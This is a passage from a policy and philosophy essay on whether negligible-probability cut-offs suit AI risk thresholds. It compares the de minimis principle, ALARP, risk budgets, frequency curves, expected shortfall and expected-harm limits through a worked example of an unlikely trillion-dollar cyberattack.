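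But then somebody has to choose the population. Suppose a new chemical gives each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and they live in 30,000 towns of 10,000. The chance that anybody dies in any one town is only about 1%, so each council might reasonably call the risk negligible. If every council ignores the risk, about 300 people will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that a principle meant for risks that will make no difference can't be right if it lets us ignore an almost certain death.

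The alternative is to apply the cut-off to everyone at once. Officials would then have to consider the whole population over the long run and all the other chemicals that companies might introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that people with limited time and information can't do this. They also note that the principle was attractive mainly because it saved effort, which this version would not do.

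This second part of the dilemma seems overstated. Officials often need only an upper limit on the total. If no more than 10,000 comparable chemicals will ever be in use, and each has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing some disaster, the total can't exceed one in 100 million. Calculating this limit is easy, but it requires good evidence that each chance is that small, which is hard to get for AI.

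Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. In their example, an analyst must rank two playground paints by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the cut-off, the analyst must rank the paints as equally good. Yet the paint without the chemical is better if such a child visits and just as good otherwise. Decision theorists say that it dominates the other paint, and most of them think that no acceptable rule can ignore dominance. A strict cut-off therefore gives no reason to take even a free precaution against a risk that falls below it.

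### What the repairs cost

The simplest repair is to use the ignored probabilities to break ties, which gives the right answer about the paint. But Kosonen shows that it fails when there isn't an exact tie. Suppose the cut-off is 3%, and compare two lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| B | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Lottery B could be the same as lottery A except that one ticket in a hundred pays $100 instead of $10. Someone who ignores the $100 prizes and rescales the other chances so they add up to 100% values A at about $5.05 and B at $5.00, so they choose the worse lottery.

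A better repair adds up, for each outcome, the chances of everything at least as bad, and ignores only the extreme outcomes for which that total is still below the cut-off. Kosonen calls one version of this stochastic discounting. It handles the 1,000 routes correctly, even if they cause different amounts of harm, because the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as the mildest of them is one in 10,000. It also avoids the mistakes about the paint and the lotteries.

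The most extreme outcomes can still account for most of the expected harm, even when they are very unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing at least a million people, including a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion. With a cut-off of one in a million, stochastic discounting treats the worst case as if it killed only a million, so it counts about 100 expected deaths and leaves out roughly 800.

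People who use this method can also lose money for nothing. In an example based on Kosonen's, the cut-off is 2%, and a woman has a 98% chance of winning $1 and a 2% chance of getting nothing. A trader offers to replace the 2% chance of nothing with a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million. Her overall chance of losing $1 million would be 1%, which is below the cut-off, so she ignores it. She pays a small fee for the swap because it raises her chance of winning from 98% to 99%. If she then learns that the coin toss is going ahead, her chance of losing $1 million is 50%, and she pays a second fee to go back to getting nothing, which she could have had without paying either fee.

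Philosophers call this a money pump. Kosonen discusses ways to avoid it, such as making a plan and sticking to it, but concludes that ignoring small probabilities has serious problems as a theory of rational choice. Few regulators will meet such a trader, but they could still approve a plan because its worst scenario is unlikely, then spend heavily to escape that scenario if it arises.

Applying the cut-off to each person's own effect causes a different problem. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many operators each have a defence system with only a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them try, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody tries. The operators can avoid this by asking whether all of them together have a significant chance. But then what one operator should do depends on how many others exist, even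 if they are far away and she can't influence them. This seems easy to accept for public policy, since officials already look at the combined effect of many people's choices.

Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* proposes a cut-off based on how abnormal an event would be, instead of how improbable. Drawing a particular lottery ticket is very improbable but normal, so it doesn't become negligible just because there are many tickets. Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) gives three arguments against this theory, and Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and suggests modifications. Even if the theory survives these objections, it would be hard to use for a new technology, because people don't yet know what is normal for it.

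### When tiny chances take over

Rejecting every cut-off also creates a problem. Kosonen illustrates it with Pascal's Mugging, a case taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. If you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more. A threat would work as well as a promise, so an official who minimised expected harm without any limit might have to obey whoever described the worst disaster.

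In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands on heads, and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give everything they own to play.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who always maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and close to death in such cases. Kosonen reports that Monton's own cut-off is about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of 51 tails in a row, and that he thinks each person may choose their own, within reason. With Monton's cut-off, the St. Petersburg game is worth about $50.

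Monton's cut-off is about two billion times lower than one in a million. His is the best-known modern defence of ignoring small probabilities, but it does not support a regulator who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of mass death. He is concerned with cases such as a mugger who claims magical powers, and a cut-off far below one in a million is enough to deal with those.

A very low cut-off doesn't entirely remove the problem. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance is above Monton's cut-off, so a large enough prize at those odds would still outweigh any certain good.

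Another way to stop tiny chances from dominating decisions is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Making a threat bigger then eventually makes almost no difference, but the same is true of making a disaster bigger. Kosonen gives an example, adapted from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in which a coin toss decides between creating unhappy lives (heads) and handing out lollipops (tails). If there are already enough unhappy lives to bring the total value close to its lower limit, one extra lollipop on tails can outweigh a vast number of additional unhappy lives on heads.

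*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory has some drawback of this kind. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving ten times as many. Most people would take the chance. If the offer is repeated, each time multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.999, and you keep accepting, then after about 13,800 steps you have given up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number.

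Someone who accepts every step and concludes that the last option is better than the first has a theory that Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who rejects a step has a timid theory, and turns down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of getting nothing. A person could also accept every step but deny that the last option is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began. The same steps apply to losses, where someone with a reckless theory could accept a certain disaster to avoid a minute chance of a vastly larger one.

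A cut-off is timid. A probability just above it counts in full, and one just below it counts for nothing.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks that recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, is less bad than the alternative. He argues that avoiding it means rejecting attractive trade-offs like the steps above, and either ranking similar pairs of gambles inconsistently or being absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Avoiding recklessness can also make a decision today depend on events in ancient Egypt. Kosonen shows that if a theory is applied to the total value of history, discovering that the ancient Egyptians were very happy could raise that total enough to change which losses one may ignore. But recklessness has further problems. Kosonen credits Beckstead and Thomas with showing that it leads to an obsession with the infinite, where any chance at all of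 an infinite reward is better than every finite good.

According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney suggests that rationality may not settle how a tiny chance of something enormous compares with the certainty of something modest, so people could reasonably choose either.

Many practical decisions can be made without answering this question. If only people alive today count, no disaster can kill more than about eight billion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing them all adds 0.008 expected deaths. That is too few to dominate a decision that affects many lives in more likely ways. If the loss also includes ten quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the same chance adds 10,000 expected deaths, and the question becomes hard to avoid. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is far from either extreme. It adds one expected death,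 and people make decisions with stakes like that all the time.

### Three reasons for setting a risk aside

People may leave an unlikely catastrophe out of a decision because they think that its probability is tiny, that nobody can estimate that probability, or that nothing useful can be done about the catastrophe. Only the first reason relies on the de minimis principle.

Even then, the principle is often unnecessary. If good evidence puts the chance of a disaster at one in a trillion and it would kill 1,000 people, the expected harm is already almost zero. The principle changes the decision only when the harm is large enough to make up for the small chance, and in those cases Parfit's engineer should take the small chance into account.

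A risk that nobody can estimate may be large. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare a coin known to be fair with one that has either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads is 50% for both, but the evidence for each figure is very different. They suggest that a defender of the de minimis principle might lower the cut-off, or not use one at all, when the evidence is poor. Aven and Seif replied that the principle is useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren responded in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Requiring good evidence would at least stop people from treating ignorance as safety, but it wouldn't remove the choice between towns and the whole country, which arises with any cut-off. Cohere's reason for leaving nuclear risks out of its framework concerned the evidence, so it doesn't appeal to the de minimis principle.

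If nothing can be done about a risk, its size doesn't affect the decision. When two options carry the same probability q of a loss L, the expected loss, q × L, is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison, whether q is one in a billion or one in ten. Limited attention can also be a reason to set a risk aside. A risk may not be worth a week of an expert's time if that week is unlikely to lead to a useful precaution, but this judgment depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

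A catastrophe can be dismissed as too unlikely to act on only until someone finds a useful way to reduce the risk. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. While nobody can reduce that chance, officials may sensibly work on other things. If an engineer then finds a way to halve it for $10 million, officials could save 500 expected lives at $20,000 each, which is very cheap by the usual standards of public safety.

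## Which rules would make a threshold count unlikely catastrophes?

Suppose a new model brings a 0.5% chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, and a separate 0.01% chance of one that costs $1 trillion. The billion-dollar attack adds $5 million a year to expected harm (0.005 × $1 billion), and the trillion-dollar attack adds $100 million (0.0001 × $1 trillion). If the developer acts only on scenarios with a yearly chance above 0.1%, it will guard against the billion-dollar attack and ignore the trillion-dollar one, which accounts for $100 million of the $105 million in expected yearly harm.

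Regulators of factories, aircraft and banks have long dealt with rare but very costly disasters. Most of their current rules would require this developer to count the trillion-dollar attack, but they differ considerably in what the developer would then have to do and how good its estimates would need to be.

### Reducing risk until the cost is out of proportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As Koessler and colleagues describe it, the framework usually has two limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the operator needn't do any more. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The British nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million a year are an example.

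The test of cost goes back to a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal decided that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if those are grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

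ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the operator must adopt a safeguard unless it can show that the cost is grossly excessive. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar attack and cost $80 million a year. It would prevent $50 million a year of expected harm, so an ordinary analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the developer would probably have to adopt it, since $80 million isn't grossly more than $50 million. If "grossly" meant more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to $150 million a year. With the 0.1% cut-off, it wouldn't have to pay anything.

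HSE has never fixed the multiple. It tells its inspectors that a larger risk justifies a larger multiple, and that they must judge each case on its circumstances. But it is firm on other points that would matter for AI. A company can't omit a safeguard on the grounds that it can't afford it. It must consider its hazards together rather than one at a time. And a practice that everyone in an industry follows may still not be good enough.

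California's law leaves open whether an event can be too unlikely to count as "foreseeable", but HSE addresses this. It says employers need to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards, and whether they must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on its consequences. On that reading, a developer could not ignore the trillion-dollar attack merely because its chance is one in 10,000.

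If ALARP's lower limit applies to each person separately, a disaster that could strike anyone in the world can fall below it and still add many expected deaths a year. HSE partly avoids this problem by telling inspectors to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. A regulator that borrowed ALARP for AI would need a lower limit for harm to the whole population as well as to each person.

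### Dividing up a total

Aviation regulators started with a total and worked downwards. When they set their limit on catastrophic failures, accident records suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share:

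1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

So one in a billion is a share of a larger risk, not a judgment about how small a chance is safe to ignore. The 100 was an assumed round number.

The same method would give AI developers a risk budget, which is a limit on total risk that is divided among the activities or actors that create it. Suppose a regulator decides that the whole industry may create at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a loss of $100 billion or more. If there are ten developers, and each has five pathways by which its models could cause such a loss, an equal division gives each pathway

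0.0001 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.000002

or two in a million a year. The trillion-dollar attack has a chance of one in 10,000, which is fifty times its share. It would use up the entire industry's budget by itself. The billion-dollar attack is too small to fall under this budget and would need another one.

The shares must add up to a fixed total, so a developer can't make a danger disappear by dividing it into many small ones, as long as it gets no new allowance for each division. If a developer lists 500 pathways instead of five, the allowance for each should be a hundredth as large.

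Equal shares can be wasteful, since one pathway may be cheap to make safe and another very expensive. American regulators of rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three, mainly to simplify licensing. The total stayed about the same, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic gas. An AI developer with one allowance of ten in a million for its five pathways could make the same kind of trade-off.

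Sharing a budget between companies is harder. If ten developers split it equally and ten more enter the market, each of the original ten loses half its allowance without having done anything. An equal split also gives a company with a few thousand customers the same allowance as one with a billion. The regulator could auction the shares or base them on benefits, but either method requires an industry total, which nobody can yet calculate reliably. Aviation avoided this difficulty by setting the limit per flight-hour, so airlines don't compete for a fixed number of accidents, but the total allowed rises with the number of flights.

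### Lowering the limit as the harm grows

A single limit on catastrophes treats a loss of $100 billion like a loss of $10 trillion. Regulators of chemical plants, tunnels and dangerous cargo often draw a curve instead. They plot the number of deaths, N, along the bottom of a graph, and up the side the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. An installation passes if its own curve stays below a limit line at every point. The line usually has the form

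F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. This amounts to setting a separate risk threshold for every severity at once.

The same graph can show losses in dollars. Suppose the limit for losses of at least $1 billion is one in 100 a year. If a = 1, the limit falls by the same factor as the loss grows, so it is one in 100,000 for losses of at least $1 trillion. The model's chance of losing at least $1 billion, counting both attacks, is 0.51%, which is within the limit. Its chance of losing at least $1 trillion is one in 10,000, ten times the limit. If a = 2, the limit for the larger loss is one in 100 million, and the model's chance is 10,000 times that.

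With a = 1, a tenfold increase in harm exactly offsets a tenfold reduction in frequency, as it does in expected harm. With a larger a, the regulator treats one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total harm. HSE's remark about the accident that kills ten people would support a larger a, but it gives no measure of how much worse the large disaster is.

Regulators have drawn these lines in very different places. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the corresponding Swiss figures were one in a billion and one in 100 billion. Part of this 100,000-fold gap may come from what each limit covers, because a single tunnel is a smaller source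 of risk than a country's traffic in dangerous goods, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

If the trillion-dollar attack would kill 100,000 people, its chance of one in 10,000 equals the British upper limit for an accident that kills only 1,000, and is 100,000 times the Swiss limit for the same accident. An AI regulator that copied an existing line could therefore get almost any answer it liked by choosing which country's to copy. It would also have to extend the line far beyond the accidents it was drawn for. If the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in 10,000 and a = 1, the limit for killing all eight billion people is about one in 80 billion a year, and no available evidence could show that a capable model meets it.

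### Averaging the worst outcomes

Bank regulators used to rely on value at risk, a measure that doesn't reflect how severe rare disasters would be. If a bank's value at risk is $50 million at the 99% level, it has a 99% chance of losing no more than that over a set period. The figure is the same whether the bank would lose $60 million or everything it has in the remaining 1% of cases.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst outcomes. At the 99% level, a bank averages the worst 1%.

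For the AI model, value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because there is a 99.49% chance that neither attack happens. The worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, a 0.01% chance of losing $1 trillion, and a 0.49% chance of losing nothing. Expected shortfall is therefore

(0.005 × $1 billion + 0.0001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $10.5 billion

Without the trillion-dollar attack it would be only $0.5 billion, while value at risk would be zero in both cases.

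Expected shortfall can also differ between risks with the same expected harm. A product that reliably causes $105 million a year in minor fraud would have the same expected harm as the model, but its expected shortfall would also be $105 million, a hundredth of the model's. A regulator who thinks society can absorb steady losses much better than sudden enormous ones could limit expected shortfall to $1 billion, which the model would exceed but the product would not.

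Expected shortfall is also useful for adding up risks. Suppose two developers each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Value at risk at the 99% level is zero for each developer, but together they have about a 1.2% chance of causing at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $1 billion. By contrast, combined expected shortfall is never larger than the sum of the separate figures. A regulator that added up the developers' figures would therefore get an upper limit on their combined expected shortfall, provided the figures were right.

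Someone has to set the confidence level in advance, though. The model's expected shortfall is $4.2 billion at the 97.5% level used in the new banking rules, and about $101 billion at 99.9%. Karim and colleagues see expected shortfall, which they call conditional value at risk, as a sound basis for cautious reporting of tail losses. They also complain that people who use such measures tend to treat everything between the threat and the loss as a black box. Banks can estimate the distribution of losses from years of market prices, but AI developers have no similar data.

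### Limiting expected harm

The most direct way to count an unlikely catastrophe is to limit expected harm. With a limit of $50 million a year, the example model would pass if the developer counted only the billion-dollar attack, which has an expected harm of $5 million a year, but fail if the developer also counted the trillion-dollar attack.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed basing common thresholds for misuse on expected harm, and worked through the numbers for cyberattacks. They apply their formula, N × P × h, to each of ten kinds of attack. They start from a worldwide baseline of $500 billion a year, which they divide among the ten kinds, and estimate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year already, 10% more with the model's help, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts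 and $4 million of harm from each success:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year. Dividing the $1 billion benchmark by this total shows that exposure would have to fall to 1.5% of its level under public access. The 90% confidence interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the 1.5% could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%, even if every other assumption is right.

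Rare disasters contribute almost nothing to this total. The four most serious kinds of attack, which include strategic attacks on a whole country, account for about $0.25 billion of the $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues got this result by assuming that AI would mainly draw less skilled people into such attacks, and that between 99% and 99.9% of these extra attempts would fail. The worst attack in their model costs only $10 billion. A limit on expected harm would count a trillion-dollar attack only if someone had included one in the model.

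About $50 billion of the estimated $67.9 billion in yearly damage comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. The benchmark is based on California's limit of $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas most of the yearly total comes from crimes that each cause far less. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. But by the same calculation, public access to a model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add about $50 billion a year, fifty times the benchmark. Either the estimate is far too high, or the benchmark would rule out public access to models that companies released years ago.

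One of their weaker-looking assumptions matters more for tail events. They assume that restricting a model to vetted customers would cut exposure to the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level under public access, but exposure to the most capable only to 9%, because a state's agents can pose as legitimate customers. These numbers are guesses, but vetting plausibly does block unskilled attackers more effectively than capable ones. It might then remove nearly all the expected harm from common crime but much less of the harm from the rare attacks that would do the most damage.

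They reached no figure for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is close to zero in the historical record, nobody has observed a full attack's success rate, and the harm is hypothetical. They did describe a threshold that could apply once experts have estimated AI's effect on each stage. A computer would simulate many combinations of those estimates, and the threshold would trigger if the 90th percentile of the increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a preset ratio, such as a doubling. Using a high percentile instead of the average is a sensible precaution, but like value at risk, a percentile doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. The result would be the same whether the worst tenth of the simulations showed a threefold increase or a thousandfold one.

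### If the guess is wrong

The obvious objection to all these rules is that the 0.01% is a guess. HSE observes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely, severe events. The table shows each rule's result if the true chance of the trillion-dollar attack were ten times lower or higher. The ALARP row assumes that "grossly" means three times the benefit.

| Rule | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
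|---|---|---|---|
| Act only above 0.1% | Ignored | Ignored | Still ignored, as it is not above 0.1% |
| ALARP: most the developer must pay each year to halve the chance | $15 million | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Risk budget: 2 in a million per pathway | 5 times too high | 50 times too high | 500 times too high |
| Frequency curve with a = 1 | At the limit | 10 times too high | 100 times too high |
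| Value at risk, 99% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $1.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $100.5 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $15 million | $105 million | About $1 billion |

Expected harm and expected shortfall depend almost entirely on the guess. The cut-off and value at risk don't change with the guess, but only because they leave out the attack, which is no advantage if the attack matters.

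A decision can be clear even when the probability of harm is uncertain. The model exceeds its risk budget at all three probabilities, so nobody needs to settle which is right before requiring more safeguards. But if the limit were $50 million in expected harm, the model would pass at the lowest probability and fail at the other two, so the result would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

The objection is stronger when people can keep adding speculative disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output, would add another $100 million to expected harm and nearly double the total. A regulator could reasonably require a description of how such a disaster could happen, and some independent evidence, before counting it. ALARP works best here because the developer has to pay only for particular safeguards that reduce the risk. If nobody can say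 what would make the $100 trillion disaster less likely, the developer doesn't have to spend anything on it. The hard limits lack this protection, which is a good reason to follow the 2024 recommendation that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them.

### Low estimates, lost benefits and missing records

A limit also gives a developer a reason to underestimate risk. The trillion-dollar attack is fifty times over its budget, but if the developer calculated the attack's chance by multiplying five probabilities, it could bring the product within the limit by dividing each one by about 2.2. Few reviewers could prove that 20% should have been 44%, because honest analysts can disagree by more than that. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of the same network attack in two ways and got 60% from the simulated tests and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities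 of its stages.

Koessler and colleagues suggest having outsiders make the estimates, or having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack. An assessor who doesn't know the other numbers can't easily aim for a particular total. OECD's account of the AI Action Summit lists how to make thresholds harder to game as an open question. ALARP reduces the temptation to underestimate risk but doesn't remove it. Below the upper limit, a slightly lower estimate only slightly reduces what the developer must spend on safeguards, whereas under a hard limit the same change could decide whether it may release the model.

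The rules might also stop people from getting things they value. Suppose the model would bring society $5 billion a year in benefits. Its expected harm is about 2% of that, so someone who decided purely by expected value would release it, but it fails the risk budget, the frequency curve and the limit on expected harm.

The regulator could allow more risk where the benefits are greater. Maritime regulators have done this by calculating airlines' revenue per death, as a measure of aviation's benefit, and applying the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it. Estimates of harm can also leave out benefits. Anterola and colleagues leave out the help AI gives defenders, which they say may be greatest against the common, low-skill crimes that dominate their total. But even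 if AI defences cancelled out all the extra harm from those crimes, about $18 billion a year in other harm would remain.

A developer whose model exceeds a risk limit can often keep much of the benefit by adding safeguards or restricting access, so the main loss may be a delay. Many people would accept a limit even if it lowered total expected benefits, because the people who benefit from a model are not necessarily the people a trillion-dollar attack would ruin. ALARP accounts for benefits less well than it seems to, because it counts a safeguard's cost to the company, including lost output, but counts the public's lost benefits only as far as they affect the company's costs. Critics also say it is vague and stifles innovation. HSE replies that ALARP never requires every conceivable precaution, and that a company needn't adopt a stricter standard merely because a few rivals have.

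The lack of failure records affects all the numerical rules. Aviation's budget started from a real accident rate. Bank regulators can check a value at risk by counting the days when losses exceeded it. At the 99% level, there should be two or three such days in a year of trading. Regulators kept value at risk for this check even after they adopted expected shortfall, because an average of rare losses is much harder to test. Nobody can check a claimed risk of one in 10,000 a year this way within a human lifetime. Anterola and colleagues say that in biology, experts can refine their estimates but cannot validate them against attacks that have never happened.

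Some of the older rules don't need such records. For a new technology with no established good practice, HSE expects a company to follow whatever existing good practice applies and then consider what more it could do. The company can often judge this without calculating a probability, because it is obvious whether a safeguard is cheap and useful. European aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. An AI regulator could similarly require at least two independent safeguards against every known route to catastrophe. Inspectors could check whether the second safeguard exists and would still work if the first failed, even without knowing how likely either was to fail.

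### Keeping capability thresholds and recording the rest

Developers could instead keep their current capability thresholds and try to cover what these leave out. They could add a safety margin, keep a register of the risks they have set aside, and set dates to review them.

A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. The margin has to cover errors in testing, which can be large. If a model fails the simulated network attack ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. About 60 failures in a row would bring that upper limit below 5%. Anterola and colleagues would trigger safeguards when the lower end of the statistical range rises above zero, which protects developers from false alarms. A developer that wanted a safety margin would use the upper end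 instead.

The margin also has to allow for users with more resources than the testers had, because a model that fails within the testers' computing limit might succeed with a higher one. On the simulated attack, models performed up to 59% better when testers gave them more computing power by allowing ten times as much text, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't measure the distance reliably, so a margin based on the number of failed trials or the size of the computing limit seems more practical, since anyone can verify it.

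In the example, a margin would help if the trillion-dollar attack depended on an ability the developer tests, because the developer would strengthen its safeguards earlier, when the attack was less likely. But no margin on a hacking test covers a disaster that comes from another ability, or from millions of people relying on the same faulty model.

A register could include those. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe how safety engineers normally identify, assess, control and monitor hazards, and formally document the risks. They criticise researchers who write frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In established practice, a safety case begins when development does and stays in use until the system is retired. A register kept that way would list the trillion-dollar attack from the first time anyone raised it, along with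 the person responsible for managing the risk, the cheapest known safeguard, and the reason nobody has adopted it yet. The register should also give a combined total, because 20 separate catastrophes at 0.01% a year each would together exceed the 0.1% cut-off.

Reviews should happen on a schedule and also after events such as a near miss, the release of a new tool that users can connect to the model, or a sharp rise in use. A review can lead to weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. HSE accepts that a company may relax its precautions if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought, as long as the remaining risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. That should make it easier for developers to record a doubtful risk, because an entry needn't commit them to a precaution forever.

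This option costs little and requires no one to agree on a probability, so developers could adopt it at once. But they might record every risk without changing what they do. Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document only formally approves a decision already made. An example would be a register that listed the trillion-dollar attack every six months with the same sentence explaining why it was too unlikely to act on. A developer could guard against this by applying the ALARP test to each entry at every review, so that it had to adopt the cheapest safeguard or explain why the cost was grossly out of proportion. If it rejected the safeguard against the trillion-dollar attack, it would have to explain why it was unwilling to spend, say, $20 million a year to prevent $50 million of expected harm.
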